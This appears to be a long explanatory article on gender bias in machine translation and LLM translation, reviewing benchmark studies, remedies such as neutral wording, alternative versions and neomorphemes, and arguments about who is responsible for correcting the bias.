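The systems used masculine forms about as often for neutral occupations as for stereotypically masculine ones, so the masculine is their default. Only a feminine stereotype weakened this default, and even then several systems used the masculine about as often as the feminine. The stereotype ratings come from an American survey published in 1975, so some occupations may now belong in a different group. If so, the true effect of stereotypes may be larger than the table suggests.

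The systems sometimes defaulted to the masculine even for occupations stereotyped as female and held mostly by women. Most of the systems used the masculine for administrative and specialised secretaries in over 80% of the French texts, although women made up more than 90% of people in that occupation in France in 2023.

The team also compared the genders each system assigned to occupations in French and Greek, and found an average correlation of 0.76. The two languages belong to different branches of Indo-European and have different job titles, so the gender a system assigns to an occupation evidently doesn't depend much on one language's vocabulary.

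Murillo and colleagues measured how strongly the share of feminine translations for each occupation correlated with women's share of that job in the Basque Country. In Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5, the highest of any system, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. Even for GPT-5, women's share of each job accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in feminine translations between occupations.

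A correlation doesn't measure masculine skew. A system could use feminine forms for 40% of nurses and 2% of engineers, which puts the two jobs in the right order but still uses masculine forms for most nurses. A high correlation is also a good result only if translations should reflect the gender makeup of the workforce.

Latxa, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with further training in Basque. This training raised the correlation in Spanish from 0.22 to 0.41 in the larger version and from 0.07 to 0.27 in the smaller one. The model had apparently learned more about who does which job in the Basque Country, or about what Basque writers assume, but it can't determine a person's gender from either when the sentence doesn't specify it.

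### Ignoring a gender that the source states

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) presents a test for translations that get a person's gender wrong when the source specifies it. Its WinoMT collection has 3,888 English sentences, of which 1,826 are about a man, 1,822 about a woman and 240 about someone of unspecified gender. Most contain two occupations and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, because the nurse is the one helping. A Spanish translation should therefore use *la doctora*, but one system wrote *el doctor*.

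Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial services and two academic systems. They used software to find the word for the occupation in each translation and identify its gender. In a sample that people also checked, the software agreed with them 87% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 90% of the time.

The commercial services gave the correct gender in 29% to 74% of sentences, depending on the service and language. Google Translate scored 64% in French, 53% in Spanish and 40% in Italian. A system that made everyone masculine would score 47%, because 47% of the sentences are about men. Scores below that are therefore hard to explain by masculine defaults alone, and probably reflect many translations whose gender the software couldn't identify. Italian *l'*, for example, is the article for both masculine and feminine nouns that begin with a vowel.

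Comparisons within one language are more informative than the overall scores. Every service did better when the person's gender matched the stereotype of the job, by 21 points for Google Translate in Spanish. Adding "pretty" before women's occupations and "handsome" before men's raised Google Translate's score from 53% to 63% in Spanish and from 38% to 49% in Russian. The pronoun in each original sentence already showed the person's gender, but the system was more accurate when the adjective added a second stereotype.

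All of these systems have changed since 2019, but other researchers still use or adapt WinoMT. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) introduced a German version with 288 sentences. German nouns for people usually mark the person's gender, so a system doesn't have to work out whom a pronoun refers to. *Die Managerin* can only mean a female manager, yet Google Translate translated it into Spanish as *el gerente*, a male manager.

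Kappl tested five translation services and one LLM, GPT-4o mini, in seven target languages. The LLM was the most accurate in every language, with scores from 55% in Russian to 96% in Spanish. Google Translate scored 43% in Russian and 67% in Spanish. Kappl concludes that the errors come from the systems and their training data, since the German source text isn't ambiguous. A service that translates through English could also lose the gender at that step.

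### Minimal pairs and prior bias

A system can translate an occupation correctly without using the pronoun that shows the person's gender. If it makes every nurse feminine, it will be right whenever the nurse is a woman. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in "he" or "she". A system gets credit for a pair only if it translates the occupation correctly in both sentences. One that ignores the pronoun will give the same gender twice and score zero, whatever its default.

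A second test replaced the pronouns with "they" and counted how often the system made the occupation masculine or feminine. The result is called "prior bias" because it shows which gender a model tends to choose without "he" or "she". Together, the two measures distinguish ignoring gender cues in the source from defaulting to the masculine.

The team tested three related LLMs on translation from English into Italian. Llama 2 is a general model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase with instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and suitable responses. The last row repeats the researchers' earlier results for an older translation system with a separate encoder and decoder.

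| Model | Men correct | Women correct | Both sentences in a pair correct | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 81% | 23% | 13% | 85% |
| TowerBase | 78% | 23% | 12% | 86% |
| TowerInstruct | 73% | 52% | 37% | 75% |
| mBART | 83% | 47% | 38% | Not given |

Llama 2 and TowerBase used the pronoun correctly in only about one pair in eight. TowerBase's overall accuracy was 47.4%, almost exactly what a system would score by translating everyone as masculine. The additional training on translations had improved the model's translations in general, but not its accuracy on gender.

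After instruction tuning, accuracy rose by 29 points for women and fell by 6 for men. A weaker masculine default could explain part of this change, since the share of masculine translations for "they" fell by 10 points. But the number of pairs with both translations correct also tripled, which a weaker default alone would not cause, so TowerInstruct must also have relied more on the pronouns. Accuracy for women in stereotypically male jobs rose from 8% to 41%.

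Manna and colleagues also examined attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. In certain parts of the network, the weight on "she" or "her" increased from Llama 2 to TowerBase, although TowerBase's translations were no better. The researchers suggest that the model learned to locate the pronoun during training on translations, and learned to use it during instruction tuning. This plausibly explains why the improvement came so late, but attention weights show only a correlation. Testing the explanation would require altering those parts of the network to see whether the translations change.

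The three LLMs didn't generally do better than older translation systems. This seems to conflict with Kappl's result for GPT-4o mini, but the tests differed in two ways. GPT-4o mini has had instruction tuning, the training stage that Manna and colleagues found helped. Kappl's German sentences also give the gender in the noun, while the English ones require a system to connect a pronoun with the right person.

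### Which models the tests cover

LLMs change faster than researchers can publish tests of them. Llama 2 came out in 2023, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the six models in the French study in 2024 and early 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both in the Basque test, came out in 2025. Newer models have superseded all of these, so their scores may not apply to the systems people use in late 2026.

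Oprea (2025), in *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, compared the two services on 175 ambiguous sentences in five target languages. Both tended to use the masculine, though ChatGPT more often offered an alternative as well. It isn't clear which version of ChatGPT was tested, and the service has run on many different models, so the result is hard to connect with any one of them.

Tests of newer models on other tasks give little basis for predicting how they translate. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) examines how ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attribute stereotyped phrases to women or men. Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed 31% of the stereotypically feminine phrases to men but only 1% of the stereotypically masculine ones to women. Two models showed a significant difference in the opposite direction, and five, including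 GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference. Because models of about the same age vary this much, a developer would need to test each one on translation itself.

### Template sentences

Most of these tests use sentences built from a pattern, which lets researchers change one word at a time, but the pattern can affect the result. The Basque sentences in the 2018 test consisted only of an occupation and the words for "is a", with no pronoun. That probably explains why Google Translate so rarely produced "he" or "she" from Basque. In 2026, Murillo and colleagues did find a strong masculine skew in translations from Basque, but these were into Spanish and French, where the occupation noun itself usually needs a gender.

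WinoMT's sentences are also unusual, since few real texts mention two people only by their jobs and then identify one of them with a single pronoun. A real article would often give a name or several pronouns, which might make the gender easier to recognise. It might also give the gender several sentences earlier, which a single-sentence test can't cover. Stanovsky and colleagues warned that developers could easily tune a system to their set. The set has also been public since 2019, so newer models may have seen its sentences during training.

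Natural text mentions too few occupations. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues searched more than 250,000 existing texts and found suitable examples for only 43 of the 436 occupational groups they wanted to cover. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the texts instead, and specialists in gender studies and social policy removed any that were unnatural or revealed a person's gender.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the six systems tested, also identified the gender of the occupations in all the translations. Its accuracy was at least 98% in French and Greek, so errors in identifying gender can't explain a large masculine skew. But the researchers measured that accuracy on texts they had produced in the same way, and it could be lower on ordinary writing.

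LLMs raise a further difficulty because their output varies. Murillo and colleagues set most of the LLMs to choose the most probable words so that others could repeat the experiment. In normal use, a model may give different translations of the same sentence, and small changes to the instructions can noticeably affect the result.

### Binary labels

Almost all of these tests count only masculine and feminine forms. GRAPE, for instance, excludes translations that don't specify the person's gender, which were fewer than 15% of the total in the tests by Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues. Suppose one system translates 90 of 100 workers as masculine and 10 as feminine, while another translates 18 as masculine, 2 as feminine and 80 with neutral wording. Both get a masculine score of 0.8 because 90% of their gendered forms are masculine, although the second system assigned an unsupported gender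 to a fifth as many people.

WinoMT can penalise neutral wording. It counts an Italian translation as an error if its software finds no gender in the word for the occupation, which is reasonable when the source states a gender but not when it doesn't. The overall scores that Manna and colleagues report imply that the models received no credit for any of the 240 neutral sentences. A system that gave every man and woman the correct gender would therefore score only 94%. A developer who relied on this score would have no reason to train a system to write neutral Italian.

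The "they" sentences in the test of prior bias are ambiguous in another way. In "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair", the developer could be someone of unknown gender or a non-binary person. A masculine translation adds information in the first case and is wrong in the second, but the test doesn't distinguish them. "They" could also refer to both people together. The 85% figure therefore measures which gender a model chooses, not how often it makes a mistake.

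### The dominance of English

English is the source or target language in most of these tests. When it is the target, a system usually has to choose only a pronoun, and it can use "they". Tests of translation into English therefore can't show whether a system chooses the correct gender for articles, adjectives and job titles, as it must when translating into Spanish.

Test sets in English also carry assumptions about society. WinoMT classifies jobs as stereotypically male or female according to US labour statistics. Kappl used German ones for the German version. Murillo and colleagues had to change currencies and emergency numbers for Basque readers and deal with occupations that had no Basque equivalent. Without such changes, a test may measure how far a system reproduces American stereotypes in a language whose speakers have different ones.

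Stereotypes can differ in content as well as strength. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) gave six LLMs a personality questionnaire in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese, and compared the traits they attributed to women and men with answers from people in 48 countries. The traits the models linked to each gender changed with the language, sometimes even when the overall level of stereotyping looked close to people's. A translation test that reported only one average per language could miss a similar change, for example if a system made different occupations feminine when translating into French from Korean than from English.

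## What a system can write instead

"I am the new professor" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but the most direct Italian translation requires a masculine or feminine article, adjective and noun. A system has four main alternatives to always using the masculine. They differ in the information they require and in what the translation loses.

| Remedy | Italian translation | What the system needs | Main cost |
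|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions | *Sono il nuovo professore.* / *Sono la nuova professoressa.* | To notice the ambiguity | The user has to choose |
| Neutral wording | *Ho appena iniziato come docente.* ("I have just started as a teacher.") | A natural phrase without gendered words | The rank of professor |
| New endings | *Sono lə nuovə professorə.* | To know that the user wants them | The result isn't standard Italian |
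| Known gender | *Sono la nuova professoressa.* | The speaker's gender | Someone has to supply it, or the system has to guess |

### Two versions side by side

Since December 2018, Google Translate has shown both a feminine and a masculine translation for some sentences. A system that does this has to detect that the source is ambiguous, but it doesn't need any information about the person. Showing both also lets users see that the original doesn't specify gender, which a single translation hides.

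Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, found that Google Translate tended to offer masculine and feminine variants in Spanish but only a masculine translation in Icelandic, which has far less training text. It never offered a neutral variant. In the proceedings of the European Association for Machine Translation's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), Michal Měchura reports that DeepL, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have also introduced ways to rewrite a translation in a different gender or form of address.

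Many translations still come in only one version. In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) sent 480 English sentences, such as "The assistant finished the work", to DeepL and Google Translate through their APIs. About 70% of the Greek, German and Spanish translations were masculine. Subtitles and product reviews usually have room for only one version, so a program that translates them can't offer readers a choice.

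The number of versions also doubles with each ambiguous person. "The doctor told the nurse that the teacher had called the engineer" has 16 possible Spanish translations, even if each person can only be a woman or a man.

*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) describes a way to avoid a long list of alternative translations. The system writes one translation and attaches a masculine/feminine switch to each person whose gender is ambiguous. In Spanish, "The secretary was angry with the boss" needs one switch for the secretary, which changes *el secretario* to *la secretaria* and *enfadado* ("angry") to *enfadada*, and another for the boss, which changes *el jefe* to *la jefa*. The system has to link every gendered word to the right person, or switching the boss's gender could also change the ending of *enfadado*, which describes the secretary.

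Měchura's tool Fairslator looks for ambiguities in the source, asks the user about each one, and rewrites the translation to match the answers. It works from English into German, French, Czech and Irish, and the University of Vienna is supporting a new version that could cover more languages.

Users can also ask an LLM for alternatives. When Hackenbuchner and colleagues only asked GPT-4o for a translation, 77% of its Greek, German and Spanish output was masculine. They then asked it for "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender" for 30 sentences, each about one person. It gave an average of 2.4 versions per sentence in Greek and 3.8 in German, and between 89% and 99% of the versions were correct, depending on the language. Almost all the Greek versions were masculine or feminine, while 16% of the German ones were neutral. Some versions differed only in wording unrelated to gender.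 Most of the alternatives requested from EuroLLM, a smaller model, were missing, unfinished or in English.

Offering a feminine and a masculine translation, even if both are perfect, helps only a user who knows the person's gender. A woman translating her own CV can pick the feminine version, but someone reading a foreign news article about an unnamed professor can't tell which version is right. Neither version suits a professor who is non-binary.

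### Wording that avoids gender

A neutral translation gives the newspaper reader a single version that doesn't add a gender the source leaves unstated. In English this is often easy. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) accepts "she", "he" and "they" as equally valid translations when a Turkish sentence doesn't state the person's gender. Italian has no equivalent of the singular "they", so a translator may have to rephrase the whole sentence.

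Researchers test neutral translation into Italian with GeNTE, a set of 1,500 English sentences from European Parliament debates. Half of the sentences leave people's gender open and half state it. Each comes with a gendered Italian translation and a neutral one by a professional translator. The sentences that state a gender reveal when a system neutralises too much, for example by omitting that a commissioner is a woman.

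In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation*, Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) tested Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 on the ambiguous half. Without special instructions, the three systems produced neutral or partly neutral wording in only about 3% of cases, mostly by accident. When given three examples of neutral translation, GPT-4 fully neutralised 65% to 70% of the sentences and partly neutralised about 15%, even when the examples contained none of the words in the test.

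The three Italian evaluators were less satisfied with how the sentences read, judging 20% to 30% of the neutral wordings borderline or not fully satisfactory. *L'autorità giudiziaria*, "the judicial authority", worked well for "the judges". But GPT-4 turned a rapporteur into *chi ha redatto la relazione*, "who wrote the report", although a rapporteur presents a report and may not have written it. It also turned journalists into "people working in journalism", which could include a newspaper's accountant.

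The evaluators almost always agreed on whether a translation was neutral, but much less on whether it was acceptable. Professional translators also differ. When three translators per language neutralised the same 200 sentences for the multilingual successor to GeNTE, their versions were identical only 9% to 15% of the time. A test that compares a system's output with one human translation will therefore reject many good neutral translations.

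That successor, called mGeNTE, has 6,000 entries and adds Spanish, German and Greek. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) used it to test five LLMs with downloadable weights. The instructions told each model to label the source sentence as gendered or neutral before translating it. The models were good at labelling, though one model scored below 75% on ambiguous sentences in Greek, the weakest result. They also translated reliably when the source stated a gender. But after labelling a sentence neutral, they still wrote gendered translations, often more than half the time.

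The models therefore had more trouble writing neutral text than recognizing when it was appropriate. Larger models generally did better, especially with detailed guidelines, and results were weaker in Italian and Greek than in Spanish and German. Savoldi and colleagues tested models available in 2024, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. An LLM judged the translations and agreed with human annotators 92% of the time.

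The systems in these tests were asked for neutral wording. Dawkins and colleagues studied whether 21 systems from a 2024 translation competition would choose it unprompted. They compared sentences that state the speaker's gender with matching ones that don't, for example by following "I think I'm talented" with either "she said" or "I said". The gendered words were adjectives, many of which have an easy neutral alternative. In Spanish, for example, a system can translate "haughty" as the feminine *altanera* or as *arrogante*, which is the same for everyone.

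When the speaker was "I" or the listener was "you", no system increased its share of neutral translations by more than 3 percentage points. Most systems used more masculine forms instead. Many Spanish adjectives have only one form, so about 39% of the Spanish adjectives were neutral even when the source stated a gender. A high neutral share alone therefore doesn't show that a system has detected an ambiguity.

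Across the 21 systems, the pronoun "they" had a larger effect in only five combinations of system and language, none involving Spanish. The largest increase was for Claude 3.5 in Icelandic, from 22% to 40%. Most of that increase came from adding an alternative ending in brackets, which isn't fully neutral because it names both the masculine and the feminine. In tests by Hackenbuchner and colleagues, "they" sometimes caused new errors, such as turning "The firefighter finished their work" into a German sentence about several firefighters.

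The choice of a neutral adjective can also reflect a stereotype. Dawkins and colleagues found that systems sometimes translated "thick" as "dumb" in contexts suggesting a man and as "fat" in contexts suggesting a woman. If neither translation changes form with gender, counting masculine and feminine endings won't reveal the bias.

### New endings and pronouns

A neomorpheme is a new ending that marks neither masculine nor feminine, such as the *-ə* in *Sono lə nuovə professorə*. The sentence keeps the word for "professor" and doesn't have to be rephrased, which avoids the loss of meaning that troubled the Italian evaluators. But the system has to put the ending on every word that agrees with the person, and Italian speakers who use such endings don't all use the same ones.

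*Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Neo-GATE, an English-Italian test that allows for this variation. Its reference translations contain a placeholder wherever a new ending belongs, so a researcher can insert *-ə* or any other ending and test a system on that version.

Systems almost never use new endings unless asked. Only four of the 21 systems in the study by Dawkins and colleagues changed or combined endings, and they did so in fewer than 2% of ambiguous cases, except for Claude 3.5 in Icelandic. Nearly all of these forms were pairs such as *o/a*, which cover women and men. Only Dubformer went beyond such pairs, using the *@* that some Spanish writers put in place of *o* or *a*.

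Neopronouns raise similar problems. These are newly coined pronouns, such as English *xe* or *ey*, that some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they". Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, translated English sentences with different pronouns into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian, using Google Translate, Bing and DeepL. When a service translated *xe* or *ey* instead of copying it, it produced a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. Some output made no sense. In German, "Olivia found eir ring" became a sentence about an *Eir-Ring*, as if that were a type of ring.

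The services didn't always use a neutral pronoun even when the target language had one. In translations from Danish into English, the three services turned *hen*, which corresponds to singular "they", into "he" about 72% of the time and never into "they".

Lauscher and colleagues also asked people how a service should translate their pronouns or their friends'. They recruited participants in 2022 through organisations for queer and transgender people. The paper reports 44 participants in its description of the main survey but 49 in its introduction. The options were to avoid pronouns, copy the original pronoun, translate it into a matching one, or list several. A matching pronoun was the most popular choice, but no option had general support, and many participants preferred solutions that avoid gender.

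German speakers who translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" themselves preferred different solutions. One repeated the name Liam, another restructured the sentence to avoid a second pronoun, a third wrote *die Person*, and a fourth used the neopronoun *dey*. Some participants used a neutral pronoun in English but a gendered one in their native language, so a service can't infer a person's German pronoun from "they" in an English text.

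The survey was too small and self-selected to show how common each preference is, but it does show that no single rule would satisfy everyone affected. Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users set their own preferences where possible and otherwise avoiding gendered pronouns.

### Supplying the gender

If the new professor is a woman and wants the translation to show it, she can tell the system. The oldest method is to put a tag giving the speaker's gender at the start of the source sentence. A system trained on many tagged sentences can learn that *professoressa* goes with one tag and *professore* with the other. *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic* (2018) used separate labels for speaker and listener, because the right Arabic form can depend on either.

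Tagging improved accuracy in some early studies, but it can also fail badly. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) compared tagging with correction by an LLM. For tagging, they further trained two translation systems, OPUS-MT and mBART, on 1,287 tagged sentences. For correction, they had the systems translate as usual, then instructed a Ukrainian LLM called Lapa to put the occupation in each translation in the stated gender.

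The test had 810 sentences, made by putting 81 occupations into ten patterns. Two of the patterns were about a woman called Anne. The table shows how often the Ukrainian translations of the sentences about Anne were feminine.

| Sentence and system | No remedy | Tagging | LLM correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anne is a ...", mBART | 42% | 9% | 83% |
| "Anne is an experienced ...", mBART | 58% | 0% | 70% |
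| "Anne is a ...", OPUS-MT | 14% | 20% | 79% |
| "Anne is an experienced ...", OPUS-MT | 37% | 5% | 58% |

In three of the four cases, tagging made the systems translate Anne's occupation as masculine more often. Feminine forms fell from 15.4% of all translations to 5.4%, although 20% of the source sentences were about a woman. LLM correction raised the figure to 22.9%. Ivanovs and colleagues suggest that the tags conflicted with patterns the systems had learned from much larger collections, and the tagged training set may have been too small. The result is evidence against adding tags to a finished system with a comparatively small training set, but not against training a system with tags from the start.

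Overall accuracy understates the harm tagging did, because the scoring counts a masculine translation as correct when the source doesn't state a gender, as in "I used to work as a ...". Under this rule, the correct answer was masculine for eight of the ten patterns, so a system that always wrote the masculine would score 80%. The tagged systems scored about 77.5%, while LLM correction brought mBART to 87%.

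Lapa also had an easier task than a translation service would, because the researchers specified which gender to use. The test therefore doesn't show that an LLM can work out a person's gender from the text. Lapa sometimes changed the adjective but left the occupation masculine, and it did worst on women in stereotypically male jobs. Ivanovs and colleagues cite an earlier English-Spanish study in which GPT-4 corrected 80% of gender problems but also made unnecessary changes elsewhere.

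Treating Anne as a woman is an assumption, though a safe one for most people with that name. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023) examines sentences with personal names as cases of ambiguous gender. A program that assigns gender tags from names will sometimes get them wrong, and a good translation system will then follow the wrong tag.

A user can avoid that error by stating the person's gender. An LLM can follow an ordinary instruction such as "the speaker is a woman" without special training. This takes little effort for one letter but more for a text that mentions many people, and the user still has to know each person's gender.

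### Guessing from the voice

A speech translation system can classify the speaker's voice instead of asking for the speaker's gender. If someone says "I'm the new professor" in a voice that resembles those of the women in the training data, the system writes *Sono la nuova professoressa*.

In September 2026 a team led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore announced a tool of this kind, HGAST, for translation from English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. In Hindi, a man says *gaya* for "went" and a woman *gayi*, while English "I went" is the same for both. According to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026), the tool works on the output of an existing translation system in four steps:

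1. It classifies the speaker's gender from the voice.
2. It examines the sentence structure to find which verb form is needed.
3. A language model substitutes words under strict controls.
4. A final check confirms that the meaning, grammar and structure haven't otherwise changed.

Developers can add the method with little work because they don't need to retrain the translation system. Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi for female speakers.

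Gaido and colleagues object that a voice doesn't reveal a person's gender, and they apply this to children as well as transgender people. High average accuracy doesn't answer the objection, because a system that gets 99% of women right may make most of its remaining errors with the same few people every time they speak. A correct guess also gives only the speaker's gender, so it doesn't help with "you are late" or "my doctor called", and it can mislead when someone reads another person's letter aloud.

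*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) accepts the objection and adds a manual setting. Users can select masculine or feminine forms, or leave the system in automatic mode, which infers gender from the voice. The system's average gender accuracy was over 90% in Spanish and Italian. A transgender woman who knows about the setting can select feminine forms, but the system still guesses for anyone who leaves it on automatic, and a non-binary speaker has no suitable option.

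### Accepted grammar and language reform

A system can give two versions, use a stated gender or guess the gender from the voice, and in each case the result is standard Italian. These options don't require anyone to decide whether the masculine is a fair default, because they replace it with the gender of a particular person. Neutral wording also stays within the existing language. *GFG* (2024), a test of gender-fair Italian, classes it as a "conservative" strategy and notes that it is most accepted in institutions. Someone who thinks that *i professori* already includes women may find the rephrasing unnecessary or clumsy, but it is grammatical.

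Using new endings means taking a position on language reform, since forms such as *professorə* are not part of standard Italian. The status of neutral forms differs by language and can change. Lauscher and colleagues noted that the French dictionary *Le Robert* had included the neutral pronoun *iel*, but that no official body had recognised an equivalent in German or Italian.

Some remedies fall between the two because they put an existing form to a new use. Icelandic and Czech have a neuter gender that speakers don't normally use for people, and some of the systems that Dawkins and colleagues tested used it for a person of unknown gender. In Ukrainian, according to Ivanovs and colleagues, non-binary people generally use plural pronouns, which have no gender. These forms are already in the grammar, but a reader may still notice the departure from ordinary usage.

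Keeping to accepted grammar also has a drawback for some users, because a neutral sentence can't make non-binary people visible. *Ho appena iniziato come docente* doesn't misgender a non-binary professor, but it doesn't show that the professor is non-binary either. Savoldi and colleagues distinguish neutral wording, which treats all genders alike, from new forms meant to provide that visibility.

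A developer can make new endings such as *-ə* optional, so that the system uses them only for people who ask for them. This leaves the decision about reform largely to users, but the developer still has to choose a default for those who never set a preference.

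## Who is responsible for correcting the bias

When Londa Schiebinger complained about masculine pronouns at a Harvard workshop in the summer of 2012, Google and several language-processing experts replied, "We can fix that!" In a column for *Nature*, Schiebinger (2014) welcomed the offer but added that "constantly retrofitting for women is not the best road forwards". She wanted researchers to consider gender from the start, when they set priorities and gather data, so that nobody would have to repair the product later.

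In 2025, Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 133 papers to see whether anyone had since fixed the problem. Fifty-one proposed a way to reduce bias, but the methods dealt with particular kinds of sentence or a few languages, and none was clearly the best. The reviewers gave two further reasons to doubt that a simple technical fix exists: the bias comes partly from inequality between women and men, which new software doesn't remove, and researchers don't agree on what an unbiased system would be. Even so, 50 of the 108 papers explicitly about gender bias treated it as a purely technical or linguistic problem.

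Developers are responsible for correcting what they can, even though gender bias has no simple fix. When a text calls someone "she" and the system refers to her with a masculine noun, the translation is clearly wrong, and better training has reduced such errors. But engineering can't settle whether *l'enseignant* is a fair translation for a teacher of unknown gender. People have to make that judgement and do the work that follows from it.

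### Causing a wrong and remedying it

The people who should solve a problem are sometimes not the ones who caused it. An engineer who has never written French may be able to change today's translations, while a French journalist who used masculine generics in 1950 cannot, even though the journalist helped to shape the texts that translation systems learn from.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, distinguished two models of responsibility. The liability model assigns responsibility to the person or company whose action led to a harm, provided they acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation. It suits cases such as a factory manager breaking labour law, but is less suitable when thousands of people contribute to a bad outcome by acting normally, as shoppers, brands and contractors do in the clothing trade. For such cases Young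 proposed a social connection model, in which everyone who takes part in the process shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting together.

Masculine output has many contributors, including writers who followed the grammar they learned at school, parties that put forward few women for parliament, and engineers who chose the search method with the best quality score. Most of them did what others in their position normally do. Young's model allows people to question this behaviour without accusing each person who took part in it.

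The comparison with clothing factories has limits. Young was writing about structural injustice, which she defined as a systematic threat of domination or deprivation for large groups. Masculine nouns are a much smaller matter than a 16-hour working day, and someone who considers the masculine neutral will deny there is any injustice to correct. But feminine translations take longer to correct, and many readers think of men first, so a more modest shared duty seems reasonable.

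Liability still matters where one company's decisions made the output worse. In Mètode's *Interview with Londa Schiebinger*, Schiebinger recalls that Google's first reaction was "we had no idea!" Under the liability model, excusable ignorance reduces blame, but Google can plausibly claim it only for the years before the workshop.

In *Two forms of responsibility*, Beck (2020) argues that Young separated blame from shared responsibility too sharply. In Beck's reading of the philosopher Hannah Arendt, people who have the power to act on a political responsibility can deserve blame for rejecting it. A developer that did nothing to create the inequality in its training texts could therefore deserve blame for ignoring it after users complained.

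### "The system only mirrors society"

One argument against a developer's duty has three premises:

1. Translation systems learn from texts that record an unequal society.
2. Their output reflects that inequality without adding to it.
3. Nobody has a duty to correct an inequality that they merely reflect.

One view is that society should change first and translations will follow. Prates and colleagues similarly wrote that systems "grow to reflect controversial societal asymmetries" without their creators' knowledge. But in their own test, the translations used "she" much less often than women's share of the jobs would predict.

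Some systems amplify the gender imbalance in their training texts, so the claim that they add no bias of their own is often false. A small test in the 2025 review also counts against that claim. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues had DeepL, Google Translate, ChatGPT and Gemini translate "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner" into Italian, German and French. The girl's partner was masculine in all 12 translations, and the boy's partner was masculine in 10 of 12. Most couples consist of a woman and a man, so a system that only reflected society would usually have made the boy's partner feminine. The reviewers suggest that a masculine default overrode the social expectation.

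Schiebinger cites an analysis of American books in which masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones by 4 to 1 at their peak in the 1960s, but only by about 2 to 1 more recently. A system trained on several decades of writing may reproduce a ratio that current writers no longer use.

The premise that nobody has to correct what they merely reflect is also doubtful. A newspaper that reprints a libel is responsible for it, even though someone else wrote it. In their 2021 review, Savoldi and colleagues trace part of the bias to the use and structure of language, but say they are "not condoning" its reproduction in translation. Knowing where a bias came from helps developers decide what to change, but doesn't excuse them for reproducing it.

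A system that matched society's proportions exactly would not amplify existing imbalances, but each translation would still contain a guess. Even if 60% of doctors were men, the system could not use that figure to determine the gender of the doctor in a particular Finnish sentence.

### "The system only follows correct grammar"

A second argument is that French and Spanish grammar uses the masculine for a person of unknown gender, so a translation that follows this rule is correct and the developer has no duty to change it. The argument is good in the cases it covers, which include *les voisins* for a mixed group of neighbours and, less certainly, *l'enseignant* for an unknown teacher.

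It doesn't cover a nurse translated as feminine when the source leaves the gender open, Finnish *hän* translated as English "he", or errors between two languages that both mark gender. In the 2025 review, an Italian speaker says he had wanted to be *un ballerino sexy*, "a sexy dancer", in a music video since he was a boy. The Italian is masculine throughout, so a translator into German only has to keep the gender. DeepL and Google Translate changed the dancer to a woman, *eine sexy Tänzerin*, while ChatGPT and Gemini correctly used the masculine. The error fits a stereotype about dancers, and following the grammar would have prevented it.

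A sentence can also have several correct translations. French grammar permits a phrase meaning "the teaching staff" as well as the masculine *l'enseignant*, so a developer who prefers the masculine needs a reason other than grammar. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained why the behaviour they studied was harmful, or to whom. They urge researchers to ask which linguistic norms a system follows and whose language it treats as ordinary or correct. They argue that beliefs about how people should speak often turn into beliefs about the people themselves.

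The defender can answer that every translator has to follow some norm, and that most readers expect the standard one. This is a fair reply, and it makes the masculine acceptable for many general statements. But the developer is still responsible for choosing among the forms the standard allows.

### "Private firms should not reform a language"

The third argument is that a translation company lacks the authority to reform a language. A language belongs to its speakers, and a popular translation service can influence how they write, but nobody elected the company that runs it. On this view, the company should keep to established usage and leave reform to the public.

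Blodgett and colleagues share part of this concern from the opposite political direction. They cite critics who say that technical remedies for bias keep technologists in charge of decisions and assume that the system should exist. A company deciding alone to end every Italian noun for a person in *-ə* would be a clear example of the problem.

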